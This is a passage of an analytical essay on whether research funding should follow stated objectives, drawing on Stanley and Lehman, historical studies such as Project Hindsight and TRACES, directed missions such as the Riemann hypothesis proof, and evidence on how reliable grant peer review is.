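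The Picbreeder evidence supports having many different judges more strongly than it supports choosing by interest. A single AI model choosing freely could still fill a gallery with soda-can lids. Scientists in one field have similar training and may well share tastes, so asking a panel of them for the most interesting proposals and averaging the answers could narrow research just as much as asking for the most important ones.

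### Whether "ambitious" just means "deceptive"

Calling the moon landings a modest goal risks making the thesis impossible to refute, because any distant target that somebody reaches could be reclassified as modest. On kingcnut's reading of the book, ambitious objectives are deceptive by nature, because an objective with an easy path that people could see wouldn't be ambitious. Stanley and Lehman encourage this reading when they write that any problem without deception is "trivial". The claim that ambitious objectives are deceptive would then be true by definition, and a funder could learn nothing from it.

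Their other definition of an ambitious goal, by the number of unknown stepping stones, is not circular, because a route can be unknown without the score being misleading. The program had no information about the route through the medium maze, yet selecting by distance worked there. How often an unknown route is also deceptive is therefore an empirical question, provided people judge how ambitious a goal is before anyone has reached it.

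A test of the strong thesis might start with goals that informed people at the time thought would need several results nobody yet knew how to get. Reviewers would rank the projects that funders could have supported then by their expected contribution to each goal. If the thesis is right, the top-ranked projects will have contributed no more to reaching the goal, for the same money, than projects researchers chose out of interest; a clearly larger contribution would show that it is wrong. Testing the weak conclusion requires comparing only the lowest-ranked projects that still got money with projects chosen out of interest and given the same sum.

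The test also has to define success. An agency that wants a malaria vaccine cares about contributions to that vaccine, while Stanley and Lehman are often content with any major discovery. Undirected research could easily produce more discoveries than directed research but contribute less to the vaccine.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

Stanley and Lehman also appeal to Wolpert and Macready's theorem of 1997. It concerns search methods that examine candidates one at a time, never look at the same one twice, and may use what they have found so far to choose the next. Let f be one possible way of assigning values to all the candidates, and d a particular list of values found in the first m looks. For any two methods a and b, the theorem says that

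Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where the sum runs over every possible f. Averaged over all possible problems, the two methods do equally well.

A small case shows why: there are three candidates, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible problems, and a searcher may look at two candidates to find a good one. Ann looks at the first and then the second, so she fails only in the two problems where both are bad. Ben looks at the first and, if it is bad, skips to the third, so he also fails in only two problems, those where the first and third are bad. Across all eight problems, a bad first candidate carries no information about the others, so no rule for choosing the next one can help.

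If the first two candidates are close relatives and always have the same value, only four problems remain. Ann succeeds in two of them and Ben in three, because Ben doesn't use the second look on a near-copy of a candidate that has already failed. So one method can beat another when the problems have some structure.

The theorem rules out the idea that steering by an objective is the best method for every conceivable problem, and it rules out the same claim for novelty search and for following one's interests. It also applies to a mixture of methods, since a mixture is itself a method, so it doesn't support dividing funding among methods. It also doesn't show that nobody can reliably reach a distant target, because research problems have structure. The same physical laws hold in every laboratory, and similar chemicals often behave alike. Which method suits research depends on how much of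 this structure there is and whether researchers can use it, and the theorem doesn't establish either.

### Flexner, Bush, Polanyi and Bernal

The case for leaving scientists alone is much older than novelty search. Abraham Flexner, the American educator who founded the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made it in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). The essay recalls a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who meant to spend his fortune on education in useful subjects. Flexner thought this a mistake. Inventors such as Marconi, the radio pioneer, relied on discoveries by people who had only wanted to satisfy their curiosity, and Gauss's apparently useless work on non-Euclidean geometry later proved essential to Einstein. Flexner also admitted that free inquiry will release "some harmless cranks" and "waste some precious dollars" (quoted by the physics blog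 Backreaction in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, 2012).

Flexner's evidence has the same weakness as Stanley and Lehman's list of inventions, because he picked the successes. He also praised Louis Pasteur, who began with practical problems and worked his way to general theory, so even Flexner's essay includes a case where a practical aim led somewhere unexpected.

Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, turned the idea into policy. In *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a report to the President, Bush (1945) called basic research "scientific capital" from which new medicines, weapons and jobs would come. He proposed a public agency with stable funds that would answer to the President and Congress but leave the method and scope of research to universities and institutes. He also wrote that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends". Stokes, in *Completing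 the Bush Model*, observes that this sounds like a definition and that many people have taken it for one.

Bush's agency had a very broad objective. "Better health" excludes hardly any biology, so a funder with that aim can still support strange work. Stanley and Lehman's argument applies to Bush's agency only if its reviewers turn the broad aim into a narrow test.

The fiercest dispute was in Britain, where the physicist J. D. Bernal argued in *The Social Function of Science* (1939) that society organised research wastefully and should plan it to meet human needs, with plans flexible enough to change as discoveries were made. He also thought that research without a public plan still had a direction, because industry and the military decided what to pay for. This is also a good objection to the stepping-stone argument, because if a funder drops its stated aim, the aims of whoever pays for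 the equipment, or of the most powerful professors, may replace it.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi opposed planning of this kind, most famously in "The Republic of Science" (1962). He compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Each watches what the others have fitted and looks for the next piece that has become possible. A central director would ruin this, because nobody can keep track of all the openings. Polanyi still relied on scientific opinion to judge whether work was plausible, valuable and original, and he accepted that requiring plausibility would sometimes suppress a good idea.

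Stanley and Lehman add a mechanism, deception, to these older arguments. Polanyi's planner fails for lack of knowledge and might do better with more, but deception can defeat even a planner who measures closeness to the goal perfectly, because closeness is the wrong thing to measure. Stanley and Lehman also add experiments that compare searches with and without an objective on the same task, where Flexner offered anecdotes. They disagree with Polanyi about peers, since they regard agreement among experts as part of the problem. In one respect their case is harder to make than Bush's, because he could promise Congress better health and more jobs, while they insist that nobody can say what an undirected search will find.

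### The case for ordinary science

Cooper and Licato agree that nobody can reliably spot transformative research in advance, and they conclude that funders should pay for more ordinary research. They draw on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that science needs an "essential tension" between work that extends the accepted theory and work that breaks with it. Most scientists spend most of their time extending the accepted theory. They explain odd results, apply known methods to new problems and collect data. Tycho Brahe, one of Kuhn's examples, recorded the positions of stars and planets more accurately than anyone before him. Darwin used established geological methods to judge the age of fossils.

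On this account, revolutions start from anomalies, and people notice an anomaly only when a detailed theory has led them to expect something else. A funder who rejects everything "incremental" therefore cuts off the supply of anomalies. Cooper and Licato want separate programmes for ordinary and transformative research, with far more funding opportunities for ordinary science but no cut in the money for transformative research. *Transformative Research As an Unrealistic and Potentially Harmful Goal* (Gravem and colleagues, 2017) also recommends giving transformative research only a subset of funds. A writer in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, worries about honest scientists whom reviewers dismiss as "small-timers with no vision", and says "We'll find out when it's done" whether a project is ground-breaking or incremental.

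Much of Kuhn's account is compatible with the stepping-stone argument. Stanley and Lehman accept objectives for ordinary projects, whose aims are modest, and if Kuhn is right, these projects produce a large share of the stepping stones. That leaves less reason to remove stated objectives from most grants. The main disagreement is over consensus. Kuhn thought that a shared theory speeds up research because scientists don't have to argue about foundations before every experiment. The maze experiments suggest he was partly right, since novelty search depended on walls to limit what a robot could do, and an accepted theory limits research in a somewhat similar way. But scientists can share a theory without agreeing on which of 1,000 proposals deserve money, and Stanley and Lehman have most reason to distrust agreement about proposals.

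Kuhn's case also rests on historical examples. Cooper and Licato don't compare programmes that favour ordinary work with programmes that favour transformative work. They say agencies have not released the data needed to make that comparison.

### Public accountability

Douglas, writing from the taxpayer's perspective, criticizes the linear model, in which society pays scientists to follow their curiosity and expects useful applications to result. Critics have attacked this model for decades. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, call innovation "complex, uncertain, somewhat disorderly" and say that smooth linear models misrepresent its causes. Douglas adds that the model has failed the public, because agencies count publications and citations but seldom check whether anyone's health or well-being has improved.

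Douglas proposes dividing research into six kinds, each with its own funding and its own test of success. They include research on a public mission, research with community groups, studies for regulators and research driven by curiosity. In mission research, the mission comes first even when something interesting turns up. Her example is a project on ecological management at US military bases, in which the Department of Defense stopped funding a line of work that was still scientifically interesting but no longer helped with decisions about the land. Stanley and Lehman would see this as discarding a stepping stone, but Douglas thinks the department was doing what it had promised. She credits military research run on such terms with the jet engine, GPS and the internet.

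She is more sceptical than Stanley and Lehman about selecting curiosity-based research. She argues that neither funders nor reviewers can know which of this work is best to pursue, by any definition of "best", until somebody has done it. She would therefore screen out incompetent proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. If she is right, choosing by interest, as Stanley and Lehman propose, has no advantage over chance and fails for the same reason as the forecasts of importance they criticise.

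She would also stop promising that curiosity-driven research will lead to applications. She thinks the public should support it because people care about knowledge, even if applications never arrive. Stanley and Lehman's case does depend on eventual returns, because they defend undirected work on the grounds that it finds more of value. In schools, they would replace test scores with teachers' reviews of one another's portfolios of past work. A research agency could account for its money in a similar way, by reporting what its grants had found instead of what applicants had promised. But if the value of stepping stones becomes clear only decades later, a review after five years will miss many of them, and a legislature that has to renew the budget every year will be tempted to ask for milestones again.

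## Whether past discoveries came from work aimed at them

Stanley and Lehman offer the "provocative hypothesis" that the people who invented the prerequisites of major inventions almost never had those inventions in mind. Since the 1960s, several groups have tried to measure something close to this, often because an agency had a research budget to defend. They traced weapons, medicines and other technologies back to the research behind them and asked what the researchers had been aiming for. Research with no assigned problem accounted for 0.2% of the steps in one study, while research done without special regard for its use accounted for about 70% in another.

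### Vacuum tubes, magnetrons and an unfinished engine

The early history of the vacuum tube supports the book's argument. The tube was first used in radio, then telephone companies used it to amplify calls, and in the 1930s physicists used it to count particles. None of these people was trying to build a computer. But the engineers behind ENIAC, the American electronic computer finished in 1945, did set out to build one, and they used about 18,000 tubes. The army paid for it because it needed artillery tables. *Horse Stalls and Barndoors*, a commentary on the history of computing, accepts that ENIAC would hardly have existed without government backing on a wartime scale, and that John Atanasoff would probably have completed a simpler computer if the war had not interfered.

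The magnetron has a similar history. John Randall and Harry Boot built a powerful version at the University of Birmingham in 1940 for the British navy, which wanted a source of short radio waves for radar. Five years later Percy Spencer, an engineer at the American firm Raytheon, is said to have noticed that a magnetron had melted the chocolate bar in his pocket, and the firm developed a microwave oven. The oven fits the hypothesis because nobody had invented the magnetron for cooking, but the magnetron itself came out of one of the most closely directed research efforts of the war.

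Other cases fit the stepping-stone argument less well. When no manufacturer would supply the Wright brothers with a light enough engine, their mechanic built one for the aeroplane. *The structure of invention* mentions technologies that emerge from years of trial, through intermediate versions that don't quite fulfil the goal. Those versions presumably closely resemble the goal.

It can be hard to tell whether a project failed because its stepping stones did not yet exist. Charles Babbage began work on a steam-powered computer in 1823 and never finished it, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lessons from the Wright brothers* presents him as the example not to follow. Yet a lack of money and a poor relationship with his engineer seem to have held Babbage back more than any missing invention did. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed a calculating engine from his later drawings,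 with parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could make, and it worked.

Anyone can add examples to such a list for either side, and the choice of inventions affects the result before anyone traces their origins. The historian David Edgerton (2008) complains that a familiar list of "important" technologies has distorted the picture of academic research in the twentieth century. Particle physics and molecular biology were a tiny part of that research, while chemistry, the largest academic science for most of the century, gets left out.

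A funder also needs more than the share of prerequisites that came from unaimed work. Call that share s, and let m be the share of research money that went to unaimed work, including all the work that led nowhere. Per dollar, unaimed work then produced

[s / (1 − s)] ÷ [m / (1 − m)]

times as many prerequisites as aimed work. Suppose s is 0.7. If unaimed work also received 70% of the money, the ratio is 1 and the two kinds did equally well. If it received 10% of the money, the ratio is 21. A list of famous inventions supplies neither s nor m.

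### Project Hindsight

In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense examined whether its research spending had been worthwhile. Teams of military and civilian scientists compared 20 recent weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Minuteman missile, a sea mine and a night-vision scope, with older equipment that did roughly the same job. They interviewed the people involved in each improvement to trace it back to whoever had the idea. They called an idea and its first successful test an "event", and documented 710 events. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), sorts the events by motive.

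| What the researchers were working on | Share of events |
|---|---|
| A system concept or a system in advanced development | 41% |
| A system in engineering development | 20% |
| General defence technology, such as rocket propellants | 27% |
| Technology outside defence | 3% |
| Science directed at a stated problem | 9% |
| Undirected science | 0.2% |

The last row represents one or two of the 710 events. If these figures described all research, the hypothesis would be mostly wrong.

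However, they describe only a narrow part of it. The teams looked for what was new since the previous model, and mostly went back no further than 1945. Maxwell's equations are essential to radar, but the old radar depended on them too, so the teams did not count them. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who summarised the project in the journal *Science* in 1967, wrote that the results do not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. The final report adds that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor.

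The findings also depend on how the teams classified research. They recorded eight important events in the history of the transistor and counted all eight as directed research because the work took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which did research with applications in mind. A physicist there who wanted to understand electrons in solids would have been classified the same way as one who wanted a better amplifier.

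The study counted research as successful if it contributed to a better weapon, which favoured people who were trying to improve weapons. Between 1945 and 1963 the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. If each dollar had been equally likely to contribute to a weapon, industry and the other agencies would have produced 38% of the events, but they produced about 6%. Defence research would probably have looked just as poor in a study of improvements to kitchen appliances.

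The report allows a rough comparison between science and technology. The department's research budget was about a third the size of its exploratory development budget, so science had about 25% of the money and produced 9% of the events. By the formula above, that is about 0.3 times as many events per dollar as technology. The report says much of the "research" money probably paid for technology, which would bring the ratio closer to 1. The comparison also doesn't measure what undirected research produced per dollar, because the department sponsored relatively little of it and nearly all the science was directed.

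Two other findings fit Stanley and Lehman's argument better. Each event had a purpose, but often that purpose was not to contribute to the system in which the team found it. The Air Force's Navaho missile programme, which ended without a missile in service, supplied guidance and propulsion technology to many other projects. The Hindsight report estimates that over 80% of events had three or more uses outside the systems studied. The teams also examined a sample of events in which scientists had gone against expert opinion. Usually, other specialists knew about the approach and disagreed about its merit, so the researcher left the group and found money elsewhere. The report concludes that every field needs several sources of funding.

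### TRACES and the length of the window

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's undirected research, answered with its own study, TRACES, which the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute carried out in the late 1960s. TRACES followed five civilian innovations as far back as the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory) and matrix isolation, a technique in chemistry. It began the history of ferrites, for example, with work on crystal chemistry in 1895 that had no connection with computers. It classed about 70% of the events in these histories as "non-mission" research, in which scientists sought knowledge with no special regard for its use.

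The usual explanation for the disagreement with Hindsight is that the two studies looked back over different lengths of time. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events had happened at least 20 years before the innovation appeared, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented research. A study that looks back only 20 years therefore misses most of the non-mission events but includes most of the mission-oriented research.

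On the TRACES figures, a 20-year window could lower the non-mission share from 70% to around 40%, but not to 0.2%. Of every 100 events, 70 are non-mission, and the window keeps 30% of those, or 21. Even if it kept all of the other 30 events, non-mission research would account for 21 out of 51, or about 41%.

The rest of the difference between Hindsight and TRACES must come from their definitions and choice of subjects. Hindsight counted research as directed if it started from a stated problem, while TRACES counted it as mission-oriented only if it served a specific application. Semiconductor work in an industrial laboratory could therefore be directed under Hindsight's definition and non-mission under that of TRACES. Hindsight also examined upgrades of existing weapons, which tend to need engineering, while TRACES examined innovations. Each study's findings favoured the kind of research that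 its sponsoring agency funded.

### The origins of medical advances

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps made the best-known attempt in medicine to trace advances back to earlier research, published in *Science* in 1976. They started with the top ten clinical advances in heart and lung medicine from the previous 30 years. With consultants' help, they examined 4,000 articles and identified 2,500 as essential to the knowledge behind those advances, according to Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010), a defence of the study. Their main finding was that 62% of the key articles reported basic research.

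Comroe and Dripps also found that 41% of the key articles had no clinical orientation when the researchers did the work. This figure is less famous than the 62% for basic research, but it matters more for the stepping-stone argument because it is a better estimate of how much work had no medical aim. At least 21% of the articles (62 minus 41) were both basic and clinically oriented. Somebody who studies how blood clots because patients are dying of clots, for example, is doing basic research with an aim. Some of the 59% that were clinically oriented, though, probably concerned a different illness from the one they later helped treat.

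Neither number is reliable. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the original, as reported, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". They then surveyed experts to choose the five most important advances in the field and used publication databases to find the research underlying them. Looking back about 17 years, they classed between 2% and 21% of that research as basic. They warn against reading too much into this result because their own method has serious limitations. One is probably, again, the short period covered. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* cites a study that traced two recent drugs over much longer periods, linking the cancer drug ipilimumab to 433 main publications over 46 years and the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor to 355 over 47 years.

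We also can't assume that every treatment came from a long history of laboratory research. *Embracing complexity* accepts that monoclonal antibodies grew out of basic science, but calls it implausible that all healthcare innovation starts there.

### Money for one disease, patents for another

Tracing inventions back to the research behind them leaves out research that led to no invention. A study can avoid this by starting with grants and tracking what they produce. Azoulay and Li (2022) report in *Scientific Grant Funding* that over 40% of grants from NIH, the US medical research agency, produce research that a company's patent later cites.

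In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat studied which diseases the company patents resulting from NIH funding were for. NIH reviewers score applications within a scientific field, but separate institutes, most of them for particular diseases, pay for the grants out of their own budgets. An application can therefore win money when an equally good one for another disease does not. By comparing research areas that gained funding because of this with areas that lost it, they estimated that an extra $10 million led to between two and three additional patents by companies. Roughly half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

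A funder who counted only patents for the intended disease would miss about half of the benefit, which is a large spillover. But aiming at a disease still works rather well compared with chance. About half of the benefit went to the intended disease, whereas only 5% would if results fell at random among 20 disease areas of equal size.

The stated aim of a grant is also a poor record of what the scientist wanted. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* quotes two biologists who admit that they and many colleagues "contrive a connection to human disease" to improve a grant or paper. If a grant's connection to one disease was contrived, a later patent for a different disease may not have surprised the scientists.

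Aimed and unaimed work can both contribute to the same discovery. Azoulay and Li give the example of Gleevec, a very effective drug for a form of leukaemia. Its development drew on NIH-funded studies of what causes that leukaemia, and also on grants from the 1980s for research on vascular disease. Once the studies had identified an overactive signalling molecule, scientists at the company Novartis looked for compounds to block it.

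The same two economists cite the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus*, which researchers funded by the National Science Foundation found in Yellowstone National Park in the 1960s. It seemed a perfect example of wasteful science. Two decades later, the biotechnology company Cetus wanted an enzyme that could survive the repeated heating in its method for copying DNA, the polymerase chain reaction, and the bacterium had one. The researchers who first recorded the bacterium had not been looking for such an enzyme, though Cetus was.

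Another of their examples is the RSA cipher, which protects much internet traffic. The foundation had given Ronald Rivest a grant for "concrete computational complexity" and did not anticipate internet commerce. The grant left the objective open, but Rivest and his two colleagues chose a target themselves. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had described in 1976 what a public-key cipher would have to do, and Rivest's group set out to make one.

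### Missions that reached their targets

Stanley and Lehman's claim that nothing reliably reaches a chosen distant target has to deal with several large projects that did reach theirs.

| Target | Not yet possible when the project began | Tools from other work |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | A self-sustaining chain reaction; separating uranium in bulk; making plutonium in bulk; setting off the bomb | The discovery of fission; the cyclotron |
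| Moon landing, 1961 | Joining craft in orbit; landing on an unknown surface; keeping a crew alive for a week in space | Missile engines and guidance; integrated circuits |
| Human genome, 1990 | Reading and assembling DNA at the necessary speed and cost | DNA sequencing; the polymerase chain reaction |

The number of steps depends on how finely one divides the work, but the genome project clearly had the fewest unknowns. Biologists could already read DNA and needed to do it far faster. The amount of sequence they had finished was also a fair guide to how close they were to the goal. The project's objective was therefore modest in Stanley and Lehman's sense, even though the project was very large.

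The atomic bomb is a harder case for the stepping-stone argument. Several essential steps were missing in 1942, and informed people thought a bomb was far off. German officials decided that year that one could not be ready soon enough to affect the war, but the Americans had one in three years. They pursued several ways of separating uranium at once, and when their first design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, they switched to another. They could tell from nuclear theory which missing steps mattered, even when a step looked nothing like a bomb.

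Stanley and Lehman could reply that the discoveries essential to the atomic bomb came earlier, from research with other aims. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found fission in 1938 while studying what neutrons did to uranium. In the Hindsight report, even the Department of Defense doubts that a search for new sources of power would have led to the atomic nucleus without the work of Curie, Fermi and others. A government that wanted an atomic bomb in 1900 would not have known which research to fund.

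America's wartime medical programme fits the same pattern. *The history and political economy of NIH peer review* (Sampat, 2023) describes a committee that concentrated on solving problems quickly and took little interest in basic research. The committee helped bring about the mass production of penicillin, which Alexander Fleming had noticed by accident in 1928. Its leaders regarded such successes as the "fruits" of earlier basic research, which they thought should be done before a crisis. They were also campaigning for basic research, so they had a reason to describe the successes this way.

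The atomic bomb and the moon landing show that a directed project can succeed even when several steps are unknown at the start, but not how often one does, because a list of successful missions is as selective as a list of lucky accidents. Other missions fell short. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, some supporters hoped for a cure within five years. Congress cancelled the superconducting supercollider, a giant particle accelerator, when it looked likely to cost $11 or $12 billion, according to an essay published by BBVA OpenMind.

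### A target named in 1859

The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians now aim to prove, was a by-product of work on counting prime numbers. In a paper on that problem, Bernhard Riemann used a function, now called the zeta function, that equals zero at infinitely many points. He thought it very likely that all of these points, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one straight line. He tried briefly to prove this, then put it aside because he didn't need it for his work on primes.

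On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

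In 1859 nobody knew which steps were missing or how many there were. The hypothesis was therefore an ambitious objective under the definition that doesn't depend on deception, and people reached it while aiming at it. But they took 167 years, so this is weak evidence that such objectives can be reached reliably.

The problem also had a misleading measure of progress, the share of the points that mathematicians had proved to lie on the line. Norman Levinson raised this share to a third in 1974, and Brian Conrey raised it to two fifths in 1989. But even a share of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because an infinite set can contain exceptions that make up 0% of it.

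The tools were built for wider purposes. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to check proofs about software as well as mathematics, and Anthropic develops Claude for general use. But the target had been useful long before anyone reached it. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved a much weaker fact about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie, and used it to prove how the primes thin out among larger numbers. Their success is some evidence against the view that an ambitious objective mainly hinders research.

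Mathematics also has lists of targets that experts drew up in advance, which the history of technology mostly lacks. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven problems and offered a million dollars for each. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, within three years, but the other six, including the Riemann hypothesis, remain unsolved. Because the list was made in advance, nobody can have picked these goals because they succeeded. However, there is no way to compare the results with what the same mathematicians would have discovered if they had ignored the list.

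### Another purpose or no purpose

The evidence doesn't support a single rate. In the 20 years or so before a technology appears, most of the steps seem to come from people working on the need it serves, at least where the technology improves on an older one. Over 40 or 50 years, more of the steps come from other work. The available figures for work without a practical aim are 41% for Comroe and Dripps's medical articles and about 70% for TRACES. Both come from people making a case for basic research, but they may also understate how much work was aimed elsewhere, because they leave out practical research that had a different invention in view. A reasonable reading is that around half or more of the distant prerequisites came from work aimed at something else or at nothing practical. The claim that "almost no prerequisite" came from work aimed at the eventual invention goes further than anyone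 has measured, and it is wrong for the final steps.

"Aimed at something else" covers different kinds of work. In *Serendipity* (2018), Ohid Yaqub sorts lucky discoveries into four kinds by whether the researcher had a target and what kind of problem the discovery solved. A targeted search may solve a different problem, or solve the intended one by an unexpected route. An untargeted search may solve a problem people already have, as X-rays did for doctors within months, or one that arises only later, as the Yellowstone bacterium did. The magnetron, the Navaho missile and much of what Hindsight recorded came from targeted work.

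Other researchers have only a very loose aim. Edgerton's chemists, who made new substances in large numbers, may often have worked this way. The legal scholar Sean Seymore (2025) argues that patent law wrongly assumes that inventors conceive a thing before they make it. He imagines a chemist who heats two substances together, hoping for an exciting new material but with no idea what will result, and gets a crystal harder than diamond. The chemist had a purpose but no objective in the sense of a result named in advance.

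Cassius Van Slyke, who ran NIH's new grants programme after the war, wrote in 1946 that "the bypaths quite often lead to more important findings" than the roads they branch from. Sampat's *Taking Stock* quotes this as part of Van Slyke's case for leaving scientists free. Van Slyke complained that wartime researchers had been forced to pass the bypaths by. That is an argument for letting researchers depart from an objective when they notice something worth following, which a funder can do while still setting objectives. Funding the work on the Yellowstone bacterium is a different decision, because the funder has to support people who have no practical goal at all. History contains good examples of both, but most of the counts don't separate them.

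## Whether grant panels reject unusual proposals

Work like the survey that found the Yellowstone bacterium usually needs a review panel's approval to get funding. Stanley and Lehman think panels often reject such work because they seek consensus. A proposal gets a high average score only if hardly any reviewer dislikes it, which is easiest for work that fits what the whole panel already believes. They would therefore give some of the money to proposals that reviewers strongly disagree about, including those that a few experts love and others think are worthless.

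Picbreeder worked roughly this way, since one user's approval was enough to put a picture in the gallery. In *The Trap of the Objective (Ep. 288)*, an interview with Jim O'Shaughnessy, Stanley argues that people draw on everything they have learned when they find something interesting, but know very little about a distant objective. If he is right, two top marks from experts contain information that is lost when the scores are averaged.

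### What a split vote would have to mean

Suppose four reviewers score proposals from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. One proposal gets 4, 4, 4 and 4, and another gets 5, 5, 1 and 1. The averages are 4 and 3, so a funder who ranks by average chooses the first.

If the scores simply measure value, that choice is hard to fault. Let p be the probability that the two enthusiasts are right about the split proposal and the two critics wrong. The split proposal is the better choice only if

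5p + 1(1 − p) > 4

which means that p has to be above three-quarters. With two experts on each side, a funder would rarely have grounds for such confidence in the enthusiasts.

But a scale that stops at 5 can't distinguish a very good project from one that might found a new field. Suppose instead that each proposal yields ordinary results worth its average score, and also has a small chance of a major discovery worth H. Call that chance q₁ for the split proposal and q₂ for the agreed one. Funding the split proposal is then right if

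(q₁ − q₂) · H > 4 − 3

If a major discovery is worth 100, the split proposal needs only one extra chance in a hundred of producing one. So the case for funding disagreement depends on whether split proposals lead to major discoveries even slightly more often than agreed ones. That is hard to check. If the chances were 2% and 1%, a study would need about 2,300 grants of each kind to have an 80% probability of detecting the difference.

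A rule that rewards disagreement among reviewers would also miss some long shots. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, explain that a single score combines how valuable a result would be with how likely it is. A reviewer who thinks a project could bring a breakthrough, but probably won't, gives it the same low score as a safe project of little value. If all four reviewers reason this way, the proposal gets 2, 2, 2 and 2, and there is no disagreement to reward. Separate scores for value and probability would show the funder that the reviewers saw a possible breakthrough.

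### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers may also give split scores because scoring is erratic. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) reports a trial in which applicants for British grants reviewed one another's proposals, which gave each proposal unusually many reviewers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consistency of the scores was 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. Roughly speaking, at 0.4, 40% of the variation in average scores reflects consistent differences between proposals, and the rest depends on who happened to review them.

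These two figures are about what one would expect if reviewers' errors were independent and partly cancelled out. If r is the consistency of a single reviewer, the average of k reviewers should have a consistency of

k · r / [1 + (k − 1) · r]

A value of 0.4 for three reviewers implies an r of about 0.18, and the formula then gives 0.67 for nine. Reaching 0.9 would take about 40 reviewers per proposal.

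Suppose an agency receives 1,000 proposals and funds 200. If scores follow a bell curve, a panel with a consistency of 0.4 would fund about 103 of the 200 proposals that an unlimited number of reviewers would rank highest. With a consistency of 0.7 it would fund about 136, and a random draw would fund 40. Three reviewers therefore do much better than chance at finding the proposals that reviewers in general like, but they still miss nearly half of them.

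Studies of real competitions have found similar instability. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis of 2,705 applications, 620 of them funded. When the analysts simulated different selections of reviewers, 59% of the funded applications sometimes lost, and only 9% of all applications won every time.

Discussion doesn't reliably solve the problem. Pier and colleagues (2017) recruited experienced NIH reviewers for four mock panels that scored the same applications. According to Wang, discussion in panels of this kind makes members of the same panel agree more but increases the differences between panels. A panel can therefore reach a consensus that another, equally qualified panel would not share.

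Reviewers can disagree without either being mistaken. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, finds that some disagreement between reviewers is irreducible and suggests that they are probably doing different things. One may be judging whether the methods will work while another judges whether the answer would matter. Adding reviewers makes the average opinion steadier, but it can still be wrong if the reviewers share a prejudice.

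### Whether average scores predict results

Ignoring the average review score does harm only if that score predicts how well the research will turn out. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared review scores with later output for more than 130,000 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. After they adjusted for applicants' past records and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the research.

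Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) replied that this average relationship hides what happens among the best-scored grants. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, the range where most funding decisions now fall, and found that the scores predicted output poorly. The two results are compatible, because reviewers may be able to tell good proposals from mediocre ones but not the best from the very good.

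Two studies that Wang cites, both from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, support the reply. In the first, researchers checked which of 6,873 grants had led to a paper among the most-cited tenth. If one grant had led to such a paper and another hadn't, the panel's ranking would put the successful one first 52% of the time, barely better than chance. In the second, they examined 165 projects that would normally have missed the funding line but were funded with temporary money from the American stimulus package of 2009. These showed no clear difference in citations per dollar from 458 projects above the line.

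The stimulus comparison gives some support to the weak conclusion, that funders should reserve some money for work without a stated aim. If the lowest-ranked funded projects are hardly better than the highest-ranked rejected ones, a funder gives up little by spending the last part of the budget differently. But the 165 extra projects had gone through ordinary review and scored fairly well, so their results provide little evidence about unusual work that reviewers disliked.

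### Whether disagreement predicts results

In a Swiss competition that Wang describes, 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals had received at least one reviewer's vote above the funding boundary. A funder who wanted to fund proposals that divided reviewers would therefore have many to choose from.

Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, tested whether disagreement among reviewers predicts more citations. They counted citations to the papers resulting from 227 biomedical grants awarded through the American Institute of Biological Sciences, most of which had about ten reviewers. Grants with the best average scores received about twice the normal number of citations for their field and year. The amount of disagreement made no difference to citations. It also didn't make very high or very low counts more common, though one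 would expect it to if disagreement marked out risky projects.

However, these 227 grants were selected from 2,063 applications, and few of them can have had one enthusiastic reviewer and several critical ones. Barnett and colleagues found that disagreement in their sample mostly came from one reviewer giving a bad score to a proposal the others liked. The sample therefore contained proposals with scores like 5, 5, 5 and 2, and hardly any with 5, 5, 1 and 1. It was also far too small to detect a slightly higher chance of a major discovery.

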